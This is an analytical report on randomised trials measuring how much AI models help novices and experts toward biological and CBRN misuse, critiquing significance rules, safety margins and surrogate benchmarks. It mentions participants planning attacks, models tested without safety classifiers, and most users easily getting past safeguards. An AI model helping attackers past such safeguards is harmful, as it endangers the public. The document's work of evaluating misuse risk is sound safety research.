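*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use the internet without AI. Each person worked alone for three days on a harmless exercise, making laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those who failed could try again.

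| Outcome | With the AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The pilot could neither establish uplift nor rule it out. The observed uplift in the first row is 40 points, but the one-sided *p*-value is 0.26, and a 95% interval designed for small samples runs from −16 to +73 points. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, a trial of this size would give a significant result only about 14% of the time.

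Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the trial lacked statistical power and describe the results as consistent with uplift. A Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter reports less carefully that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

The exercise was also too easy. When most of the control group can finish, the AI group has little room to do better, so the researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Experts also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, which makes even the control group's success rate hard to interpret.

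The researchers concluded that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail how participants use the model and where they go wrong. During preparations for the pilot, for instance, an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that did not exist. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but o1's answers were so long that they slowed people down.

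Observations like these can show how a model helps and where a safeguard might work, but they cannot provide an upper bound. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and the confidence interval already accounts for it. The researchers suggest a rule of thumb for sizing the AI group based on an attacker's persistence. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the researchers would start with at least 100 people, to catch uplift that leads to success about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would still contain no such success 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 300 people.

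### A rule that favours small trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports Amazon's much larger study of a model it had not yet released. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Another group never used the model, and a third used it from the start. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped to write.

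| Domain | Without, then with the model | Without only | With only | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | No | 69% |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | No | 19% |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | No | 26% |

The group sizes add up to 531, slightly more than the published total. The last column gives the share of ratings in which experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better. That share was high for chemical plans, even though the study found no material uplift for them. A model can therefore give expert-level answers without improving people's plans measurably more than an internet search does.

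One of the paper's comparison tables lists the study as a randomised trial, but in describing their method the researchers say only that they tried to balance the groups by participants' experience with language models. Without random assignment, the groups may have differed in other ways.

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if the model improves at least one score by at least 10% of the scale and the improvement is statistically significant. The model must meet both conditions for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The significance test uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons to limit false alarms from testing many scores. They say these conditions ensure that the measured uplift is a substantive improvement and not noise.

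These conditions make a false alarm unlikely but also make it easier to miss a dangerous model. Suppose there are 20 scores, each from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model raises one of them by 20 points, twice the material amount. In a trial the size of Amazon's chemical study, the comparison of plans written from scratch would detect this about 99% of the time. With a quarter of the participants, the detection rate would fall to 38%. A developer following this rule could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people or adding more scores.

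Requiring uplift in both comparisons weakens the rule further. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the technical side, and the study recorded no material uplift. An attacker who already has a plan would benefit from that operational help.

The rule did identify the radiological uplift. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filter, and a retest no longer found material uplift. The paper does not give the size of the retest, and the model would probably have passed a small enough one even if the changes had achieved nothing.

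A margin would reverse the incentive. The developer would have to show that the upper bound on every score is below 10% of the scale. Under the same assumptions, if the trial found no difference on a score, the bound would be 6 points with as many participants as Amazon had and 12 points with a quarter as many, so only the larger trial would pass on that score. The developer could also drop the Bonferroni correction, because a dangerous model would pass overall only if it passed on the score where it is dangerous, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

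### A stricter significance level

The 2026 guidelines on randomised trials in AI evaluation, by Gipiškis and colleagues, recommend a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could set bad precedents for a young field. They allow less strict levels for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group.

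If one in ten of the effects that researchers test is real and their trials have 80% power, 36% of significant results at the 0.05 level are false. At the 0.005 level, about 5% are. According to the Center for Open Science's *We should redefine statistical significance*, keeping the same power at the stricter level takes about 70% more participants. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% would then take about 240 participants in each group instead of about 140. With 140 in each group, power would fall from 80% to about 50%.

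A stricter significance level suits a claim that AI makes workers more productive, where the danger is believing in an effect that does not exist. But if a developer treats every non-significant result as reassuring, a stricter level makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. If declaring a model safe instead requires rejecting the hypothesis that its effect is at least as large as the margin, a stricter level makes a wrong declaration of safety less likely. At a one-sided level of 0.005, the upper bound in the invented trial with 400 people in each group rises from 7 to 8.6 points, which is still below the margin of ten.

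*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a non-significant result does not mean there is no effect. For trials that aim to show little or no effect, it suggests equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is small in either direction. It also asks researchers to state in the abstract whether they are testing for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, or only exploring. Readers can then interpret a null result in light of what the trial was designed to test.

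These guidelines imply far larger samples than current trials use. Under them, researchers without better information should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 significance level with 80% power requires about 170 to 300 people per group. Testing whether one type of participant gains more than another requires roughly four times as many. The research community has not yet systematically reviewed the guidelines, and nobody has shown that following them improves trials.

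### Getting more out of few people

Pooling several outcomes can provide more information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the trial with 153 novices, combined different laboratory tasks in a post-hoc analysis and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling narrows the interval if the AI has a similar effect on each task. But if the AI raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on one task out of five and has no effect on the rest, the average gain is only 6 points, which understates the danger when that one task is the step that normally stops an attacker.

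Repeated measurements of the same people provide less information than measurements of different people, just as similar test prompts provide less than distinct ones. If each person's results have a correlation of 0.5, ten people who each attempt six tasks provide the equivalent of about 17 independent results, not 60. Testing each person both with and without the AI removes the differences between people from the comparison, so with the same correlation, the trial needs about a quarter as many participants as one that compares separate groups. The drawback is that people learn from the first round. In Amazon's study, no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from four extra hours of work.

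Expert graders can give a score where a simple test records only pass or fail, which makes small improvements visible. But they also add noise. The guidelines recommend a minimum reliability of about 0.70, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between pieces of work. At that level, a trial needs about 43% more people than it would with perfect grading. Using several graders for each piece of work reduces the noise, and Amazon used four to six per plan.

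More graders do not help if they disagree about what would happen in reality. For Amazon's biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts on terrorist operations put it at about 20%. The study used the lower average, which was below the 4% threshold for concern. Both panels had assessed the whole plan; using the lower average might have made sense if each had judged only its own part. The higher average would have put the biological plans above the 4% threshold, but still below the threshold for successfully delivering a weapon.

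A Bayesian analysis can use a prior to include evidence from outside the trial. Suppose that none of five people with the AI succeeds. If the developer starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, the 95% upper bound is 39%. If the developer's prior is worth 50 earlier failures, the bound is 5.2%, but the same prior already gave a bound of 5.7% before the trial began. Almost all the reassurance comes from the earlier failures, so a reviewer would need to know who those people were, which model they used and what they were trying to do.

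## What have trials of AI help in biology found?

On written biology tests, people who can use AI do much better than people who have only the internet. In the one large trial that put novices in a laboratory, AI made no clear difference to how many finished the work. Both findings came out in February 2026, and participants in the two studies used many of the same models. A safety claim about biological misuse therefore depends heavily on which result better predicts what an attacker could do.

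### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded the trial. The researchers consulted the Forum on the design, but the Forum had no authority over it.

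None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and four in five were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 participants had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how well the filters worked.

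Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus could not replicate by itself. The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to work out the method, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and try again if they failed. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

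The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks:

| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Core: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core: molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Core: virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

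None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least nine in ten sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the internet-only group, and this difference is significant (*p* = 0.025). However, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and when people with poor attendance are left out, random assignment protects less well against other differences between the groups. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

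The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. (Active Site's public summary gives 16 of 17, which matches the count for the three core tasks alone.) This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead in one task is counted several times. A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached. With that method, Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

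So the AI group probably got further, although it did not finish more often.

### Which effects the trial excludes

The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI having cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. Only nine people finished, and if two more people in the AI group had done so, the ratio would have been 1.18.

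The trial is more informative in percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. When planning it, the researchers assumed that AI would raise the completion rate from 19% to 40%. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The trial excludes gains of that size, which is why it surprised many experts. But both predictions also implied that AI would slightly more than double the completion rate, and a doubling is well inside the interval for the ratio.

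The two scales give different impressions because the internet-only rate is uncertain. If its true value is 4%, a rise to 9% would fit the data. That would be a gain of only five percentage points, but it would more than double the number of people who succeed.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI and set no margin for a safety claim. Applying the one-sided 95% standard for such a claim afterwards gives an upper bound on the benefit of about 5.4 points. The trial would have passed with a margin of ten points and narrowly failed with a margin of five. The researchers estimated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

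Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. The pooled model gives two further estimates, and both are easy to confuse with the first one:

| What the ratio describes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core tasks, from the nine people who did | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the core tasks, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
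| Success at a "typical" new task of this kind, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The figure of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence, so neither instance confirms the other. In the first row, it reflects how few people finished. In the last row, it applies to a single task rather than the whole sequence, and it depends on the model's assumption about how much the five tasks have in common. Active Site's summary gives 0.69 to 2.4 as its best estimate of the uplift. That range comes from the middle row, although the summary gives it right after the raw completion rates.

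If the pooled model is sound, AI available in mid-2025 may have raised a novice's chances of success at a typical task by 50%, or even doubled them, but it did not triple them. Under the model, the probability of at least some benefit on such a task is about 86%.

### Much larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a desk. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and some programming experience, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

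AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little over threefold. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts without it 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is good evidence that assisted novices can do well on these tests but much weaker evidence about whether they could replace an expert.

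Chance is unlikely to explain why AI helped so much in this study and so little in the laboratory, where the odds ratio for finishing the core tasks was 0.78. If AI helped equally in both studies, a gap this wide would arise only about 2% of the time, though this calculation assumes that the two studies' intervals fully capture their uncertainty. Most of the written answers came from the same ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than ordinary novices at getting help from AI.

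AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of problems, a long virology task on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key published paper, and they think this changed the task from finding information to reading it. If they are right, AI's advantage elsewhere came partly from finding information, and that advantage shrinks when people already have a good source. The result is a little uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

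### Why the two results differ

Laboratory work takes manual skill, which people usually learn by watching someone. In the Active Site trial, participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This suggests that text is a poor substitute for a demonstration.

The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. The AI group had its largest lead in cell culture, which depends on the kind of technique people normally learn from a mentor. The AI group did no better in molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty was in work done at the computer. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so they failed at something quite close to a written test. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

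Novices may also be bad at using AI. In the desk-based study, models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. In the laboratory, some people in the AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph might help a model identify what had gone wrong.

If poor use were the main problem, one might expect heavier users to have done better. The trial found no clear sign of this, but it couldn't have detected a moderate effect. Each standard deviation of extra use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture (interval 0.71 to 2.73). The comparison is also hard to interpret, since people who are struggling may ask for more help.

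The third explanation is that the studies counted different things as success. Written tests use well-formed questions, usually written by experts, and give credit for each answer separately. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and describe it, and one serious mistake can spoil weeks of work. The hardest task also limits how many people can complete the whole sequence. Only 16% of the AI group succeeded at molecular cloning, so no more than 16% could have completed all three core tasks, however much AI had helped with the other two.

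This last explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the AI group's lead at most steps and the lack of a difference at the end, but it does not rule out the others. Researchers could help tell them apart by having experienced AI users write the prompts for some novices. If those novices did much better, poor use of the AI would be an important part of the gap.

What held novices back affects how long a reassuring result is likely to last. People will get better at using AI, and newer models will make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials, but a lack of manual skill may hold novices back for longer. Anyone who uses the laboratory result in a safety case has to say which obstacle the case relies on.

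### From attack plans to trained biologists

In earlier trials, people wrote plans, which is cheaper than doing laboratory work. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had people with different levels of expertise plan biological attacks with and without a language model. It found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of plans, but the participants used public models that sometimes refused to help. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial the same year used a research version that refused less often. Answers scored higher for accuracy with AI, by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

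Anthropic later gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI, even though OpenAI had run an earlier study. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's testing showed notable uplift and contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

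In 2026 attention moved to people who already know biology. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model, includes two uplift trials. In one, participants wrote a virology protocol, and in the other they planned a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card's risk evaluations, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol. In the planning trial, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on an anonymous wiki, reports an average of 6.5 critical failures for Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people with only the internet. These figures are second-hand and the two sources differ slightly, so they are best treated as approximate.

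A fall from 11.6 critical failures to 4.3 is large, but its practical meaning depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose that one critical failure ruins a protocol and that failures occur independently and at random. A person with Mythos Preview would then write a protocol with no critical failures about once in 70 attempts, and a person with only the internet about once in 100,000. The uplift would be more than a thousandfold as a ratio but only 1.4 percentage points as a difference, which a small trial would almost certainly miss. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since some people are better than others, so these numbers only illustrate how much the choice between a ratio and a difference matters.

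The same summary reports 5.6 critical failures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6. If both figures are right, people did slightly worse with the newer model. The most likely reason is chance variation between small groups, in which case the improvement of about two failures from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is also uncertain.

Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. It concluded that the model still fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the following model, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably remains below the threshold. However, it objects that the conclusion may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom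 assessed help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic has disclosed no independent check.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave a similar assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff with expertise in virology and molecular biology say that the model gave them meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), although it still needed human input. There was no comparison group, so their opinion does not measure the size of the effect.

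None of this work by trained people took place in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a laboratory experiment in which GPT-5 proposed a method and revised it over several rounds, but the experiment tested the model's suggestions, not how much the model improves what people can do. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory uplift trial, with novices or experts, that used a model released that year. The Active Site trial remains the best laboratory evidence, though its models are more than a year old.

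### Whom the participants represent

A developer who cites the Active Site trial needs to know whether the participants benefited more or less from AI than an attacker would. The trial differs from a real attempt in several ways, some of which raise the measured benefit while others lower it.

People with biological training probably gain more from AI help than novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. The trial is therefore likely to understate the uplift for them. In OpenAI's 2024 figures, experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, but those differences were not statistically significant. Trained people may need less help with routine work, but this counterargument is weaker for tasks outside their own specialism.

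A determined attacker would also probably gain more from AI than a paid volunteer. The participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and the rules forbade them to study the subject outside the sessions, whereas an attacker could practise for months. But the trial also barred participants from asking other people for help, which makes AI look more useful than it would be to someone who could hire a technician or ask questions on a forum.

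The participants also scored higher than most adults on a reasoning test, at about 115 against an average of 100. In the internet-only group, people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups therefore probably finished more often than a random sample of adults would have. The trial found no sign that reasoning ability changed the uplift, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

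Because the trial used harmless materials, its uplift in percentage points is probably higher than it would be with dangerous ones. Active Site notes that the virus in its trial is generally simpler to produce than influenza, and fewer people in either group would finish a harder task. If AI multiplies the completion rate by 1.4, it adds 2.6 percentage points to a rate of 6.6%, but only 0.04 points to a rate of 0.1%. On harder work, the ratio could fall because models make more mistakes, or rise because the internet is less useful.

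The trial also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials, and if AI helps with those stages, the trial underestimates its effect. The trial also used models without safety classifiers, so it overestimates the help that real users would get from a model released with working safeguards. The size of that overestimate is unclear. In the desk-based study, about 90% of participants with AI reported no difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

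Eight weeks is short for this kind of project, and more time could have widened or narrowed the gap between the groups. The AI group was further along at almost every step when the trial ended, so more of its members might have finished in a longer trial, in which case the result understates how much AI helps. But if AI mainly saves time, the internet-only group would eventually catch up. Catching up is more plausible for cell culture, which most people managed in the end, and a wider gap is more plausible for the full sequence, which hardly anyone completed.

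Overall, the differences give more reason to suspect that the trial understates the uplift for a capable and persistent attacker than that it overstates it, but they don't show by how much. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes in a February 2026 post for METR that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. The trial's paper warns against using it to estimate the worst case.

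### How quickly a result goes out of date

Companies launched four frontier models during the trial, but participants had access to only two of them, GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The result therefore reflects models from the first half of 2025.

Later models score much higher on written tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the novices with AI scored 28% on the virology problem-solving test. *Section 2* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, working alone, later scored 48% and 57% on the same test. Nobody knows how those gains would affect laboratory work, since the 2025 models already did well on such tests without raising completion rates.

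If a trial shows that a model gives substantial help, a better model will probably give at least as much, but a finding of little help is only weak evidence about later models. Anyone using the 2025 trial in a safety case for a late-2026 model would therefore need to argue that more than a year of progress has made little difference to how much AI helps novices. The expert trials provide some evidence against this.

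The internet-only result should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do without AI, and they can now start from a completion rate of about 7% under these conditions. This baseline will change as search engines and video sites improve. Later trials will also need their own control groups, because their participants may differ from those who joined in 2025.

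### Regular trials to check the cheaper tests

Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is enough time to run benchmarks but not a laboratory trial. Benchmark results were reassuring while models scored below experts, because a model that knows less than an expert is unlikely to replace one. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous or just good at tests.

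In his post for METR, Righetti proposes that companies keep running benchmarks for every model, while a separate programme of randomised trials, perhaps two a year, checks what the scores mean in practice. He says cost is not the main obstacle. By his figures, the Active Site trial cost less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing several models together is cheaper than testing each separately. The shortage is of people who can organise such a trial. Righetti has an interest in the proposal because he helped to run the trial and hopes to see Active Site expand, but the argument about timing does not depend on that.

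Regular trials of this kind would be good at detecting large changes. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of an uplift that would matter for policy. Another trial of the same size, with the same completion rate in the internet-only group, would detect an uplift of 15 points about 80% of the time and an uplift of five points between 20% and 30% of the time. Regular trials would also detect improvements in how people use AI, which no benchmark score can show.

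It is harder to check how well benchmark scores predict laboratory uplift, because that requires trials of models with different scores. Unless each trial tested several models in separate groups, two trials a year would provide only four comparisons in two years, each with a wide uncertainty interval. By then, models might all score at the top of the benchmark, so their scores could not predict differences in uplift. Regular trials are therefore more likely to show that a benchmark has become misleading than to make its scores reliable predictors of uplift.

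The results would also arrive late. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February. If new trials started every six months, lasted two months and took another six to report, a model released just after one trial began would be tested in the next, and its results would come out about 14 months after its release. Righetti expects experienced teams to work faster.

Because of this delay, he limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse to a meaningful degree. If a trial shows that a model gives more help than the benchmarks suggested, the company can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that the argument fails if the possible harm is too great or the wait for the next trial is too long.

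Releasing a model is only partly reversible, even if it stays on the company's servers. New safeguards can stop further help, but they cannot take back what a user has already learned or saved. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when an attacker would need the model's help throughout a long project than when a single good answer would be enough. If a company publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, users can keep their copies and remove the safeguards. A trial would then have to come before the release, and Righetti himself is sympathetic to the view that running one for every model is infeasible.

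## What do other fields require before they accept surrogate evidence?

Other fields have relied on surrogates for much longer than AI developers have. Drug trials measure cholesterol because heart attacks may take years to appear. Researchers test anthrax treatments on animals because infecting people would be unethical, and engineers now certify nuclear warheads without test explosions. These fields accept a surrogate only under certain conditions, some of which they adopted after a surrogate misled them.

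### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that a drug trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Using a surrogate can make trials shorter and smaller, because the measurement usually changes sooner and in more people than the outcome does.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement counts as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Let *x* be the treatment, *s* the surrogate measurement and *y* the outcome. At a single point in time, his two main criteria are

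*P*(*y* | *s*, *x*) = *P*(*y* | *s*)

*P*(*y* | *s*) ≠ *P*(*y*).

The equality means that once a doctor knows a patient's measurement, also knowing the treatment doesn't improve the forecast, so the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. The inequality means that the measurement helps predict the outcome. Prentice's full version uses the rate of the outcome at each moment and the history of the measurement up to then. It also excludes treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

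Suppose that 20% of patients with a high reading die within a year, compared with 5% of those with a low reading, whichever treatment they have. A drug that moves 40 of every 100 patients from high to low then prevents six deaths. If the drug also causes eight deaths in some other way, two more patients die even though the readings improve, and death rates among patients with the same reading are no longer equal across treatments.

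A surrogate's validity depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. For breast screening, he considered using advanced cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that breast cancers outside it carried almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with advanced cancer had the same risk of death. A definition that meets one requirement may fail the other.

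The equality is hard to confirm because researchers have to show that the treatment has no effect beyond the one the surrogate captures. As with uplift trials, a small study that finds no such effect may have missed it. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the criteria match Prentice's definition only for binary endpoints. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

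### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent irregular heartbeats, which are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Doctors hoped that suppressing the irregular beats would save lives. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for people with severe arrhythmias. No trial had shown that the drugs prevented deaths, but more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996).

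The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in heart attack survivors with mild symptoms or none. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an initial phase in which 2,309 patients tried the drugs. A drug suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, and the investigators then randomly assigned these patients to that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate.

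After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, summarised in Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the additional deaths were sudden deaths of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent, with 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

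The investigators did not know whether their result applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result too far, from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. Evidence of harm also needs a linking assumption, but it is reasonable to ask for less support for that assumption when withholding a drug than when giving it to hundreds of thousands of people.

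### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A correlation between patients shows that those with worse readings tend to have worse outcomes, but a drug developer needs to know whether *changing* the reading with this drug changes the outcome.

A drug's effect on a surrogate measurement may not predict its effect on patients, for several reasons. The measurement may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in the harm. The disease may also do harm in several ways, of which the drug blocks only the one that the measurement reflects. Or the drug may help in a way that the measurement misses, so the surrogate understates its benefit. Fleming and DeMets were most concerned about drugs with unintended effects unrelated to the disease.

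Treatments that lower cholesterol have not always reduced total deaths. In an analysis of 50 trials of such treatments, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

A treatment can also interfere with the measurement of the surrogate. One prostate cancer prevention trial used biopsy results as its surrogate. Fleming and DeMets worried that the drug would change the size and texture of the prostate, so biopsies might give a different rate of false positives in the treated group.

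The same thing can happen when one AI model grades another. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* gives a worked example in which the grader is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer when it comes from the new version of a system. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

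Safety training could create a similar problem. Among models that were not trained for a safety test, those that give fewer harmful answers on it may be less dangerous. But if a developer trains a model on prompts like those in the test, its score can improve without the danger falling by as much.

### Validation across many trials

Statisticians test whether effects on a surrogate predict effects on the outcome by treating each completed trial as one data point. They plot how much the treatment changed the surrogate against how much it changed the outcome, and calculate *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a study of lung cancer, rates an *R*² above 0.9 as excellent and one of 0.25 or less as poor. It also calculates the surrogate threshold effect,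 the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a real effect on survival.

A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well but still be a poor predictor of a treatment's effect across trials. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink on immune drugs called checkpoint inhibitors live longer than those whose tumours do not. But across 24 trials discussed in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020), the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was only 0.57 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.89). The effect on tumour response therefore explained about a third of the variation in the effect on survival.

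DeMets and colleagues ask for a detailed understanding of the disease and of how the drug acts, as well as a strong relationship across past trials, because the next drug may have a side effect that the earlier ones lacked. They consider a validation specific to a drug or class of drugs. Blood pressure has met these requirements for drugs that lower it. Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for use a similar ranking, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. Biological plausibility is the weakest support, and agreement between treatment effects across randomised trials is the strongest.

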